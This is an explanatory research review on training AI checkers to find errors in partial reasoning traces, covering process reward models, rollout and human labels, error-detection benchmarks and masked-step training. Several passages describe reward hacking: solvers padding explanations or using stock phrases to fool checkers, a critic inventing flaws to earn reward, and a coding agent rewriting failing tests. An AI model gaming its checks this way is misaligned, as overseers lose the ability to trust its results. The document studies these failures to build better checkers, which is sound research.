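# Training models to detect errors in other agents' partial reasoning

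## What it means to check unfinished reasoning

Large language models usually work through a hard problem in writing before they answer it. The written steps form a reasoning trace, which a second model can check for mistakes. The solver is the model that does the work, and a checker is any model that judges it. Researchers train checkers to pick the best of several attempted solutions, to give a model in training more detailed feedback than "right" or "wrong", and to help people supervise systems whose work they can no longer check unaided. Often the checker sees the solver's complete solution. Partial reasoning, also known as a prefix, is a trace that stops before its end. It is harder to check because there is no final answer to rely on.

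### Why not wait for the answer

An early mistake tends to ruin what comes after it. If a solver gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, and never corrects itself, it gets t steps right in a row with probability p^t. At p = 0.99, it gets a hundred-step task right about 37% of the time. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, start from this formula and show that real models can do worse. They gave models a dictionary that paired words with numbers, asked for a running total as new words came in, and altered the earlier turns so that a chosen share of the totals were wrong. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100, and larger models were no more resistant. Models that reason at length before replying were largely unaffected, but even they would get a wrong total by adding correctly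 to an earlier wrong total.

Waiting is even riskier when the solver is an agent, meaning a model that calls tools and changes things in the world. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, distinguishes checks on a whole plan before it runs, checks on each action during the run, and checks on the log afterwards. Checks on the log come too late to prevent harm. Bad actions also don't always raise an error. Althoubi (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, tested file edits that specify their target by line number. When the file had shifted by a single line, 99.1% of these edits overwrote the wrong place without raising any error.

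*Trajectory-Level Speculation with Semantic Verification for Tool-Using Agents* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes SpecAgent, a system that checks an agent's steps just before an error would become permanent. A small model drafts a few steps. It runs lookups immediately, because the system can delete a wrong lookup from the history, but holds the first action that would change anything, such as a refund. A much larger model then reads the draft, keeps the longest acceptable run of steps from the start, and repairs the first bad one. It discards everything after that, including steps that look fine, because they rest on a mistaken premise. On simulated airline customer service, the pair succeeded in 86.0% of attempts, the same as the large model working alone and six points above the small one. This figure measures finished tasks, not how many bad steps the large model caught.

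Some work, such as a proof, also has no final answer to compare with a key. Even when there is one, a solver can reach the correct answer through flawed logic or lucky errors, as Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) point out in *DeepSeekMath-V2*. For *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had mathematicians check solutions by open models of the time. Among the solutions with correct final answers, the share containing a mistake ranged from 3.5% on grade-school problems to 51.8% on the hardest olympiad-level set.

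### One solution, six tasks

Take an invented problem. A shop buys 12 boxes of 20 pencils. It sells a quarter of the pencils at 30 cents each and the rest at 20 cents each. How much money does it take in? A solver writes:

1. 12 × 20 = 240, so there are 240 pencils.
2. A quarter of 240 is 60, so 60 pencils sell at 30 cents.
3. The rest is 240 − 60 = 160 pencils.
4. The first group brings in 60 × 30 cents = $18.
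5. The second group brings in 160 × 20 cents = $32.
6. The total is $18 + $32 = $50.

Step 3 is the first error, meaning the earliest step that is wrong or does not follow from the steps before it. The rest is 180 pencils, and the shop takes in $54. Researchers have turned situations like this into quite different exercises.

| Task | What the checker receives | A good response |
|---|---|---|
| Label each step | All six steps | 1 and 2 right, 3 wrong; 4 to 6 are debatable |
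| Name the first error | All six steps | 3 |
| Restore a hidden step | A corrected copy with step 3 blanked out | 240 − 60 = 180 |
| Judge the question | The question alone | Sound; without the number of boxes, unanswerable |
| Write a critique | All six steps | "Step 3 subtracts wrongly. The rest is 180, so the total is $4 too low." |
| Continue the work | Steps 1 to 3 | Correct the 160 and finish at $54 |

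Labels become debatable after step 3. Step 4 is right and does not use the bad number. Step 5 correctly multiplies the wrong quantity, so it could be labeled either way. For this reason, Zheng and colleagues ask only for the earliest error (they count steps from zero and use −1 for "no error").

A model can identify the wrong step in a solution without understanding the fault. For example, its critique could correctly say that step 3 is wrong, but give as the reason that a quarter of 240 is 80, when it is 60. The critique would get full marks for locating the error but wouldn't help anyone fix the solution. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) therefore scores whether a model correctly calls a solution flawed separately from whether the flaw it describes matches the one an expert found.

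In masked-step completion, the checker restores a hidden step and never has to identify an error. It only has to produce a step that fits the surrounding text, which can be misleading. If step 3 of the flawed copy is hidden but "160 × 20" stays visible, the step that fits best is the mistake. In question judging, the checker decides whether a question is complete, consistent and worth asking, which requires no trace. When the task is to continue from step 3, a program can check the result, but a model that ignores the three steps and starts afresh also arrives at $54. Success therefore shows that the model can recover from the error, but detection has to be inferred.

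What the checker sees matters as much as its task. If it sees all six steps, it can solve the problem itself, compare $54 with $50, and know there is an error before examining any step. With only steps 1 to 3, it has no final answer to compare with its own. The critics in ProcessBench read whole solutions, so their scores are not direct evidence of how well they would check prefixes.

### Valid, promising, familiar

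"Good so far" can mean at least three things, and a checker trained on one of them may be poor at another.

The prefix may be valid, meaning that each step is correct and follows from the question and the steps before it. Or it may be promising, meaning that work continuing from it is likely to end at the right answer. The usual way to estimate this is to sample several continuations, or rollouts, and count how many end at that answer. If 15 of 20 rollouts end at the right answer, $54, the estimate is 0.75. The estimate depends on the solver as well as the prefix, and a stronger solver will usually raise it. The prefix may also be familiar, meaning that it looks like what a good solver would write. A language model assigns a probability to each next piece of text, and *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues, 2026) describes how to combine such probabilities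 into a score for how plausible a candidate text is.

Validity, promise and familiarity can differ, as they do in steps 1 to 3 of the pencil solution. The prefix is invalid, because 240 − 60 is not 160. It may still be promising, since a careful solver that rereads its work will catch the slip, and nine rollouts in ten might end at $54. It also looks familiar, because it differs from a model answer by one digit. A checker that outputs 0.9 here could accurately estimate the chance of a correct final answer while missing the subtraction error.

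A correct and useful step can also look unusual. Suppose that after step 1 the solver writes that the average price is 22.5 cents, because a quarter of the pencils sell at 30 cents and three quarters at 20. This is valid and leaves only one multiplication to reach the answer, but most solvers would not approach the problem this way, so a checker that rewards familiarity may mark it down. An olympiad solution can begin with correct, conventional steps and still be very unlikely to succeed if the solver cannot find the next idea.

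Lee and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, call the first property validity and place the second under utility, a step's contribution to reaching the right answer. They also list groundedness, which fails if a step misreads 12 boxes as 10, and coherence, which fails if the 180 in a corrected step 5 appears without explanation. They conclude from published results that confusing validity with utility does harm, because among checkers built on the same base model, those trained on utility labels were markedly worse at judging validity than those trained on validity labels.

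### Process reward models, critics and verifiable rewards

A process reward model scores each step of a solution. In the notation of Gadetsky and colleagues, x is the problem, y₁ to y_t are the steps so far, and the model outputs r_t, the probability that step t is correct given x and those steps. The score doesn't depend on anything after step t, so the model is designed to work on prefixes. The probability that step j is the first error is the product of the r values for all earlier steps, times 1 − r_j. With scores of 0.99, 0.97 and 0.10 on the pencil solution, step 3 is the first error with probability 0.99 × 0.97 × 0.90, or about 0.86. Some models that are also called process reward models instead output the probability of eventual success. The difference is usually due to the training labels, which can come from human annotators or from rollouts.

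A critic writes its assessment in words. It may be a general model with a suitable prompt, as in ProcessBench, or a specially trained model. It can reason before giving a verdict, and a person can read and dispute what it writes. But written assessments are hard to reward properly. Shao and colleagues trained a critic of mathematical proofs by rewarding it when its score for a proof was close to an expert's. They noticed that it could earn the full reward on a flawed proof by giving the right score and describing flaws that it had made up.

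Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards can train both solvers and checkers. The model makes many attempts at a task, a program compares each result with a known answer and returns a reward, typically 1 or 0, and the training makes rewarded attempts more likely. In the pencil problem, the program would look for 54 from a solver and could look for 3, the number of the faulty step, from a checker. Such rewards are hard to cheat as long as the program is trustworthy, according to *VeriGate* (2026), but they are sparse, because a single number for the whole attempt does not indicate which steps earned it. A process reward model can supply a reward at every step, but it is itself a learned model with blind spots. A solver in training may learn to exploit these instead of reasoning better, which is called reward hacking.

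### Measuring a checker

Precision is the share of a checker's flags that fall on faulty items, and recall is the share of faulty items that it flags. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2PR/(P + R), which is low whenever either is low. All three depend on the threshold for raising a flag. AUROC, which does not depend on a threshold, is the chance that the checker scores a random faulty item as more suspicious than a random correct one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking.

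Precision depends heavily on how common errors are. Besides file edits, Althoubi tested a rule-based program that screens shell commands. It catches 95.8% of invalid commands and wrongly flags 10% of valid ones, which gives a precision of 0.975 on a test set where 80% of the commands were invalid. If only 1% were invalid and both rates stayed the same, then out of 10,000 commands the program would catch about 96 of the 100 invalid ones and wrongly flag 990 of the 9,900 valid ones. Recall would not change, but precision would drop to about 0.09 and F1 would drop from 0.966 to about 0.16. Anyone planning to use a checker on mostly sound work should first recalculate its precision for the error rate they expect.

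Papers also use "F1" for different measures. In ProcessBench it is the harmonic mean of how often the checker locates the first error in flawed solutions and how often it passes correct ones. One small mathematics model passed every correct grade-school solution but located only 15.5% of the errors, so it scored 26.8 out of 100. Because the two accuracies are calculated separately on flawed and correct solutions, this score does not fall when errors are rare, and a high score does not guarantee high precision in use. Recchia and colleagues compute an ordinary F1 but treat correct solutions as the positive class, so their score measures how well a model recognises correct solutions.

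### How far the skill has to travel

A checker shows transfer if training it on one kind of work improves its results on another. The more the two kinds of work differ, the more impressive the transfer is.

Models trained to detect errors can do poorly even on new problems in the same subject, the smallest shift from their training data. Zheng and colleagues report that Skywork-PRM-7B, a process reward model, scored 70.8 on grade-school problems but only 21.0 on the hardest olympiad-level set.

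Moving from mathematics to other subjects is a larger change. FindTheFlaws contains expert-annotated errors in medicine, science, law, computer code and Lojban, a constructed language. Each item is still a question followed by a written solution, but finding the error requires knowledge that a model does not gain from practicing on mathematics.

In an agent's action log, a step is an action and its result, and whether it was a mistake depends on the goal and on the state of some outside system. Evidence of a mistake may also arrive late. *Lost in Recovery* (2026), a study of agents that operate a computer, prompts checkers to go back and flag an early action if a later screen shows that it led to the wrong state. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, examined 95 failed runs and placed the origin of the typical failure about a fifth of the way in. In 72%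 of the runs, the log contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those no agent acted on that evidence. A language model annotated the runs, so the exact percentages deserve some caution.

Checking a model's conduct is least like checking the pencil problem. The checker looks for problems such as sycophancy, where a model tells users what they want to hear, or reward hacking, as when a coding agent rewrites the tests that its program fails. Every step of such a trace can be valid, since editing the test file does make the tests pass. The fault is in the agent's goal, and a checker that has only looked for subtraction errors has had no practice at finding it.

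## Scoring each step of a solution

A process reward model learns from labeled prefixes. For the problem and the steps up to y_t, the target is a label z_t for the latest step, usually 1 if the step is good and 0 if it is bad. Training compares this label with the model's score r_t. For a solution with T labeled steps, the standard loss is the cross-entropy:

L = −Σₜ [ z_t log r_t + (1 − z_t) log(1 − r_t) ], summed over t = 1 to T

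Training changes the model's weights to lower this total over many solutions. In the pencil problem, steps 1 to 3 are labeled 1, 1 and 0. Scores of 0.99, 0.97 and 0.10 give a total loss of about 0.15. If the model instead gave the faulty third step a score of 0.90, the loss on that step alone would be 2.30.

A standard language model reads from left to right, so its output at the end of step 3 can depend only on the problem and steps 1 to 3. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) trained their scorer to predict a label after the last token of each step. A single pass over a finished solution then scores every prefix, with no need to split the solution up.

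The same loss works whatever the labels mean, so whether r_t estimates validity or promise depends on the labels. Most of the disagreement about process reward models is about where the labels should come from.

### Human labels

In 2022, Uesato and colleagues compared scorers trained on step labels with scorers trained only on whether the final answer was right. The two led to similar results on grade-school mathematics. Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI repeated the comparison with a stronger base model, far more human feedback and harder competition problems from the MATH dataset.

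Their solver was a version of GPT-4 they trained to write one step per line. Annotators marked each step positive (correct and reasonable), negative (incorrect or unreasonable) or neutral. Neutral steps were subtly misleading, or valid but a poor idea, so even these labels partly reflect usefulness as well as validity. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, has 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems.

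Annotators stopped labeling at the first error. This avoids debatable labels after a mistake, and it takes about as much work as judging the whole solution, since a person without an answer key must find the first mistake anyway. It also means the scorer gets no training on what to output after an error.

To choose most of the solutions, the team repeatedly retrained its scorer and sent annotators the wrong-answer solutions that the current version rated highest. If the pencil solution had scored well despite ending at $50, it would have been a good candidate, because the scorer would have been wrong about at least one of its steps. *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (2025) reports that about 95% of the data was selected this way. In a smaller experiment, Lightman and colleagues estimated that this selection made each label as useful as about 2.6 uniformly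 chosen ones.

They tested the process reward model with best-of-N selection, in which the solver writes N solutions, the reward model picks one, and a program checks its final answer. With up to 1,860 solutions per problem, its choices were right on 78.2% of 500 held-out MATH problems. It beat both majority voting and an outcome reward model, which gives one score to the whole solution, and its lead grew with N. On more than 200 recent exam questions in calculus, chemistry, physics and competition mathematics, the process reward model scored 72.9%, the outcome reward model 63.8% and majority voting 61.3%.

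The main comparison was confounded because the outcome model had trained on ten times as many solutions, selected in a different way. To control for this, the team used its large scorer in place of human annotators and trained small models on identical solutions with different labels. The models trained on step labels performed better at every data size. Part of their advantage over models trained with answer checking arose because answer checking marks a solution correct even when it reaches the right answer by bad reasoning. But they also outperformed models trained on the large scorer's whole-solution labels, which are less prone to that error.

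All these results measure how well a scorer chooses among finished solutions. A scorer does well if it ranks solutions with right answers above those with wrong answers, which it can do without locating any errors. The way step scores are combined into one number also matters. Lightman and colleagues multiply them, which gives the probability that every step is correct but penalizes longer solutions. Six steps scored at 0.97 each give 0.83, while twenty give 0.54. Other teams use the lowest step score, which is 0.97 in both cases.

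### Rollout labels

Annotating 800,000 steps is expensive, and fewer people can annotate harder subjects. In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) replaced the annotators with a program. They define the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer. To estimate this, a second model, the completer, continues the solution K times from the end of the step, and the program compares each final answer with the known one.

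If c of the K rollouts end correctly, there are two ways to turn c into a label. The soft label is c/K. The hard label is 1 if any rollout succeeds and 0 if all fail. Let q be the completer's true chance of success from this prefix. The soft label then equals q on average, with a standard deviation of √(q(1 − q)/K), so more rollouts make it a better estimate of q. The hard label equals 1 with probability

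1 − (1 − q)^K

which approaches 1 as K grows, for any q above zero. At q = 0.05, it is about 0.34 with eight rollouts and 0.96 with sixty-four. With enough attempts, almost every step gets a hard label of 1.

Neither label measures whether the step is valid. For example, if the completer continues the pencil solution from its faulty step 3 and corrects the error in seven of K = 8 rollouts, the step still gets a soft label of 0.875.

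A harder problem is to count the ways 18 dominoes can cover a board of 3 by 12 squares. The answer is 2,131. A solver begins, "The board has 36 squares, so every covering uses 18 dominoes." This step is correct, but nearly all the work remains. If the completer solves the problem from there one time in twenty, the probability that all eight rollouts fail and the correct step gets a label of 0 is 0.95⁸, or about 0.66.

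| Step | Valid? | Rollouts that succeed | Soft label | Hard label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pencils, step 3: "240 − 60 = 160" | No | 7 of 8 | 0.875 | 1 |
| Dominoes, step 1, all rollouts fail | Yes | 0 of 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Dominoes, step 1, one lucky rollout | Yes | 1 of 8 | 0.125 | 1 |

An obvious fix is to score each step by how much it changes the chance of success. The domino step leaves that chance at one in twenty, so it should not count as a mistake. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) describes a rule of this kind, which subtracts the score at the end of the previous step from the score at the end of the current one. But the pencil error only lowers the number of successful rollouts from, say, eight out of eight to seven. A flawless prefix with a true success rate of 95% would also fail at least one of eight rollouts about a third of the time. Because the solver is good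 at recovering from errors, the drop is too small to distinguish from chance.

The Math-Shepherd experiments used eight rollouts and the hard label, mainly because a yes-or-no label fits ordinary language-model training. To check label quality, the team annotated 160 steps of grade-school solutions by hand. With four rollouts from a 70-billion-parameter completer, the hard labels agreed with the human ones 86% of the time. Agreement then fell as the number of rollouts rose, because more faulty steps led to a correct answer by luck, as the formula predicts. The labels were also worse when the completer had not seen the questions in training. These 160 steps of easy arithmetic are weak evidence about the quality of labels on olympiad problems.

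The resulting scorers were still useful. When they chose among 256 solutions to each problem from a 70-billion-parameter solver, accuracy on 500 MATH problems was 44.5%, compared with 40.4% for an outcome model and 39.4% for majority voting. They also beat a scorer trained on PRM800K. Wang, Li and colleagues attribute this to their dataset being four times as large and to its solutions coming from the kind of open model being tested, whereas PRM800K's came from GPT-4.

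Step labels can also come from a formal proof tool, as in *LeanPRM* (2026). Gadetsky and colleagues use no step labels and instead distill an ordinary language model's judgment of solutions into a dedicated scorer.

### Finding the first error

ProcessBench requires a checker to identify the faulty step, which removes the shortcut that best-of-N selection allows. Of its 3,400 cases, 400 are on grade-school problems and 1,000 come from each of three harder sets. Twelve open models wrote the solutions. Annotators with doctoral-level training located the first error in each solution, and Zheng and colleagues discarded the roughly 30% of solutions on which no three out of five annotators agreed. This makes the labels more reliable, but it probably also removes some of the hardest cases.

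The table gives F1 scores as ProcessBench defines them.

| Checker | Type | Grade school | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | Scorer, rollout labels | 47.9 | 29.5 | 24.8 | 23.8 | 31.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | Scorer, human labels | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 |
| GPT-4o | Prompted model | 79.2 | 63.6 | 51.4 | 53.5 | 61.9 |
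| QwQ-32B-Preview | Prompted reasoning model | 88.0 | 78.7 | 57.8 | 61.3 | 71.5 |
| o1-mini | Prompted reasoning model | 93.2 | 88.9 | 87.2 | 82.4 | 87.9 |

The scorer trained on human labels did far better than the one trained on rollout labels. Zheng and colleagues trained the human-label scorer themselves, after removing problems that also appear in ProcessBench. The Math-Shepherd team found the opposite, but on a different task. Promise is a good guide to which finished solution has the right answer, but a poor one to where a solution first goes wrong. Zheng and colleagues say rollout labels are weak because they depend on the model that produced the rollouts, so they may not suit other models' solutions, and because many rollouts on hard problems reach the right answer through faulty steps. The comparison can't isolate the effect of the labels, since the two scorers also started from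 different base models.

Prompted reasoning models did best, even though they had not been trained for the task. They can reason in writing before answering, while this kind of scorer outputs its score immediately. The open prompted models also had eight attempts each, with the answer decided by majority vote.

The prompted models also saw the final answer, while the scorers judged each step from the prefix alone. These results don't show how much of the gap would remain if o1-mini saw only prefixes, but the final answer probably helps it a good deal on problems it can solve unaided.

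### Long traces

The solutions in ProcessBench average five to nine steps. Reasoning models write much longer traces, with false starts and corrections. *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces DeltaBench, a set of 1,236 such traces from models such as DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ. The traces average about 4,400 tokens. Fewer than half are on mathematics, and the rest cover programming, science and general reasoning. Annotators divided each trace into sections, 16 on average, and the checker has to find every faulty section. Its score is an ordinary F1 for each trace, averaged over traces.

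All the models scored poorly on the long traces. The best trained scorer, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, reached 29.2 out of 100, and a version ten times larger reached 26.4. GPT-4-turbo, which is not a reasoning model, was the best prompted model at 40.8. DeepSeek-R1 scored 28.4, and o1-mini, which was far ahead on ProcessBench, scored 19.9. The two benchmarks differ in length, subject, solver and task, so we can't attribute the reversal to length alone. But it shows that a high score for finding the first error in a short solution is a poor predictor of performance on long traces.

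The scorers' figures also depend on a crude cut-off. He and colleagues flag any section that scores more than one standard deviation below the dataset's mean, regardless of how many sections are actually faulty. A test without a cut-off gave better results, with the section that Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B rated lowest in a trace being faulty 49% of the time. The scorers' performance also varied less with trace length, while prompted models did clearly worse on traces of 4,000 to 7,000 tokens than on the shortest ones. He and colleagues attribute the scorers' steadiness to their taking the sections one at a time.

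The models in both benchmarks date from 2024 and early 2025, and much stronger ones now exist. *LSR-Ben* (2026) includes GPT-5.5 in its ProcessBench comparison, along with scorers trained on subjects other than mathematics. *GPRM* (2026), which shows a scorer its earlier verdicts before it judges the next step, still uses GPT-4o (61.9) and o1-mini (87.9) as its proprietary baselines, so beating them is less of an achievement than it was in 2024.

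Scorers in recent work are still less reliable on harder problems. *VeriGate* compares Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B's scores for whole solutions with the correctness of their answers. The two agree reasonably well on MATH problems, but on harder sets many correct solutions get low scores. Each solution's score is the product of its step scores, which penalizes longer solutions and may explain some of the low scores.

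### When the score becomes the reward

A scorer that only ranks finished solutions can do limited harm because it doesn't change the solver. When its scores are used as the reward in training, the solver learns to raise them. Wang, Li and colleagues rewarded a 7-billion-parameter solver after each step, which raised its accuracy from 77.9% to 84.1% on grade-school problems and from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH, larger gains than an outcome model produced. Afterwards, however, the scorer was no longer good enough to help the improved solver on MATH. Using it to choose among the solver's solutions gave 41.1% accuracy, compared with 42.3% for majority voting.

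Training on step scores alone can also produce a much less accurate solver than training on answer checking. In *VeriGate*, a 1.5-billion-parameter solver whose only reward was the product of its step scores got 31.2% of grade-school problems right, compared with 71.1% when trained on answer checking. Its solutions had neat, numbered steps and stock phrases that earned high scores. On hard problems, they averaged 0.51 from the scorer used in training but only 0.03 from Math-Shepherd, a scorer not used in training. A 7-billion-parameter solver was barely affected, at 92.0% against 92.3%. The paper proposes using step scores only when every attempt at a problem fails the answer check. With that rule, the small solver reached 72.1%.

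In mathematics, nobody can compute the true quality of every step in every rollout, so it is hard to tell which fault in a scorer caused the damage. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a setting where this computation is possible. Its solver explains the decisions of an authorization policy, a set of rules that allows or blocks an action based on ten features, such as the tool and the user's role. The features have only 124,416 possible combinations, so a program can work out exactly which features settle each decision.

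Suppose a policy blocks an action because the tool deletes files and the user is a guest. An explanation that cites only those two features has a precision and recall of 1. One that cites all ten features also has a recall of 1, because it includes both relevant features, but its precision is only 0.2. The exact reward is the F1 score of precision and recall, minus penalties for excessive length or a wrong decision, so the longer explanation gets about 0.33 at best. A checker that tests only whether the cited features are enough to settle the decision gives both explanations full marks.

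The team built seven faulty checkers and trained a 4-billion-parameter solver against them for 150 steps per run. The exact checker also scored every rollout, but its scores did not affect the runs with faulty checkers. The solver's true reward was 0.731 before training. The table shows its true reward on unseen policies after training, with two figures where the team trained it twice.

| Checker used as reward | Fault | True reward at the end |
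|---|---|---|
| Exact | None | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Sufficiency | Ignores padding | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Recall only | Also ignores padding, by another formula | 0.692 |
| Outcome only | Checks the decision and ignores the reasons | 0.714 |
| Noisy, 15% | Randomly misreads which features the solver cites | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Coarse | Confuses related features | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Outdated | Lacks one of the policy's rules | 0.875, 0.840 |
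| Language model judge | Judges for itself which features the solver cites | 0.865 |

By the end of the first sufficiency run, the checker's score was 0.940, but the true reward had fallen to 0.667. The solver had learned to pad its explanations, and late in training it cited eight features when three determined the decision. The outcome-only checker failed because nearly every explanation already stated the right decision. All the attempts in a group therefore got the same reward, and the solver learned nothing from 137 of the 150 steps.

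The outdated checker gave scores far below the true ones and did no measurable harm. The reason lies in the training method, which compares several attempts at the same task and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If the true rewards are 0.9 and 0.6 and a harsh checker gives 0.6 and 0.3, the better attempt is still 0.15 above average. What does harm is putting attempts in the wrong order. Arunkumar and colleagues measure this as selection error, s, the probability that a checker prefers the worse of two explanations. With u as the share of training steps that carry any signal, they fit

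damage ≈ β × s × u

where damage is the true reward lost relative to training with the exact checker. For checkers that score too high on average, β is 1.81, and for those that score too low it is 0.77. With s = 0.2 and u = 0.5, over-acceptance costs about 0.18 and over-rejection about 0.08.

They attribute the difference to the solver's ability to exploit over-acceptance. Once the solver happens to try padding and gets a high reward, it pads more, so the checker's mistake affects a growing share of the rollouts. A checker that wrongly rejects good work wastes some of the training signal but does not reward any particular bad habit.

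This account is plausible, but the experiment doesn't fully separate the direction of the error from its regularity. The checkers that ignore padding err in the same way every time, while most of the over-rejecting runs used random noise, which a solver can't learn to exploit. Arunkumar and colleagues also cite a study by Mitsuhashi and colleagues in which random false rejections did more damage on grade-school mathematics than random false acceptances. The safer conclusion is that a checker is especially dangerous when it consistently accepts something the solver can easily produce.

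The size of the effect is also uncertain. Ten further runs used a second implementation and two different models. The sufficiency checker did some damage in all of them, but only between 0.017 and 0.096, compared with about 0.22 originally. The estimated ratio between the two values of β was 3.2 instead of 2.3, with an interval from 1.0 to 10.5. The damage also depended on the solver's starting ability. With one weak model it was a negligible 0.017, and it rose to 0.087 after extra preparation made the model better at the task.

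Nobody in this study trained a step scorer for mathematics, and citing reasons for a decision is different from reasoning in steps. There are still reasons for concern about such scorers. A hard rollout label is 1 even if only one rollout succeeds by luck, so the labeling method favors acceptance. On the MATH part of ProcessBench, the Math-Shepherd scorer passed 82% of correct solutions but located the first error in only 18% of flawed ones. Some of the misses were probably flags on the wrong step, which also count as failures, so the scorer probably accepted fewer flawed solutions outright than the miss rate suggests.

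Arunkumar and colleagues recommend measuring selection error before training starts, using pairs of explanations whose true ranking is known. For a mathematical scorer, these would be pairs of annotated prefixes, including some padded or polished to look better than they are. An average score measured after training can fail to reveal selection error. In the team's test on real public policies, its padding solver had the highest F1 of any version, 0.779, because it cited almost every feature and the gain in recall outweighed the loss in precision.

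## Filling in a hidden step

Human step labels are expensive, and rollout labels count bad steps as good when a solver happens to recover from them. Masked-step completion needs neither kind of label, because a program hides part of a written solution, the model being trained tries to restore it, and the original text is the answer key. The idea comes from BERT, a 2018 language model that learned by guessing hidden words in sentences.

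To restore a missing step, a model must know something about how steps depend on one another, and a checker needs the same knowledge. But most experiments with this kind of training have only measured how well models solve problems afterwards, so it is less clear whether it produces better checkers.

### How MR-RLVR makes its exercises

*Masked-and-Reordered Self-Supervision for Reinforcement Learning from Verifiable Rewards* (Wang, Gao and Ke, 2025) adds completion exercises to reinforcement learning. The method, MR-RLVR, addresses two weaknesses of answer checking. A program can check the result of a calculation but not a proof, so answer checking can't use most theorem-proving text. The model also learns nothing from a problem when all its attempts fail. A model that succeeds 2% of the time will fail all of sixteen attempts with probability 0.98¹⁶, or about 0.72.

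The solutions come from two collections, DeepTheorem (mostly proofs) and DeepMath (calculations). DeepSeek models wrote the DeepMath solutions and often rechecked their own work, which could give away hidden content. The team therefore had another model, o3-mini, rewrite these solutions without the rechecking, which makes the exercises cleaner but removes examples of a solver checking itself.

A third model, DeepSeek-R1-0528, selects what to hide. The team prompts it to copy out the key formulas and theorem names, with the most important first. They keep only solutions with at least seven hidden items, to avoid trivial exercises. The paper also mentions hiding whole reasoning steps, but the prompt has no instruction to select them. The model in training therefore usually restores part of a step and can still read the words around it.

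There are two tasks. In the first, the model receives a problem and a solution with blanks, reasons in writing, and lists the missing items in order. In the second, it receives the shuffled steps of a solution and returns their numbers in the right order. DeepSeek-R1-0528 also decides where one step ends and the next begins.

Training has two stages. Stage I uses 20,000 of these exercises and gives no reward for final answers. In Stage II, the resulting model instead writes complete solutions to 5,000 calculation problems, and the reward depends only on the final answer. These problems come from the Stage I data, so the model has already seen them with parts of their solutions.

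### Rewards that depend on a reference solution

For the first task, a program picks h of the blanks at random and averages the model's scores on them:

r_mask = (1/h) Σₖ match(m̂ₖ, mₖ*), summed over k = 1 to h

Here m̂ₖ is what the model wrote in blank k and mₖ* is the original content. MathRuler compares the two mathematically, with textual similarity as a fallback. If h is 4 and the model restores three items exactly but gets no credit for the fourth, the reward is 0.75.

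For the second task, the reward is 1 minus the share of steps in the wrong position:

r_order = 1 − (misplaced steps)/n

With two of six steps misplaced, the reward is 1 − 2/6, or about 0.67.

Both rewards measure agreement with one particular solution, and a valid answer can differ from it. In the corrected pencil solution, step 4 calculates the revenue from the first 60 pencils. It does not use step 3, so the order 1, 2, 4, 3, 5, 6 is as logical as the original, but that order earns only 0.67. Counting positions can also penalize one misplaced step heavily. If the model gets steps 2 to 6 in the right sequence but puts step 1 at the end, every step is in the wrong position and the reward is 0.

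The paper gives a worked example of each task. In the completion example, the model is told that two binary numbers have no 1s in the same place and has to write an equation for their sum. It used exclusive-or, another operation on bits, instead of a plus sign, and the paper marks this as wrong. But the two operations give the same result for such numbers, so the model's equation is true. Although it fit poorly in a sentence about addition, a checker would be wrong to label it false.

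The reordering case better illustrates the difference between restoring a proof and checking one. The model receives six shuffled steps of a proof that, under certain conditions, one can differentiate an integral by differentiating the function inside it. It puts the steps in a sensible order, but the theorem as printed is false. Let f(x, y) be 1 when y < x and 0 otherwise, and integrate over y from 0 to 1. For any x between 0 and 1, the derivative of f with respect to x is 0 at every y except y = x, so the integral of the derivative is 0. But the integral of f is x, and its derivative is 1.

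The proof goes wrong where it introduces an integrable function that bounds certain quotients, because the theorem's assumptions don't guarantee that such a function exists. The model's commentary correctly describes this step as necessary for the argument but doesn't address where the bound comes from. A good checker would have stopped at this step. The reward depends only on the order of the steps, so a model can get full reward without detecting the problem.

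### What the training improved

The team trained two small models, Qwen2.5-3B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. The baseline is the same model trained on answer checking alone with GRPO, a method that compares several attempts at a problem and reinforces the better ones. The tests are MATH500 and three sets of American competition problems (AIME24, AIME25 and AMC23). Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. The team estimates it from n = 64 solutions to each problem, of which c are correct:

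Pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), averaged over problems

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a.

| Model | Test | GRPO | MR-RLVR | Change in points | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | AIME24, Pass@1 | 5.63% | 6.30% | +0.67 | +12% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | AIME24, Pass@5 | 14.29% | 13.20% | −1.09 | −8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | AIME25, Pass@1 | 2.03% | 2.76% | +0.73 | +36% |
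| Qwen2.5-3B | AMC23, Pass@1 | 36.13% | 40.82% | +4.69 | +13% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | MATH500, Pass@1 | 63.30% | 65.87% | +2.57 | +4% |
| DeepSeek distilled 1.5B | AIME25, Pass@1 | 15.94% | 17.24% | +1.30 | +8% |
| DeepSeek distilled 1.5B | AIME25, Pass@8 | 29.50% | 35.43% | +5.93 | +20% |
| DeepSeek distilled 1.5B | MATH500, Pass@1 | 78.05% | 78.51% | +0.46 | +0.6% |

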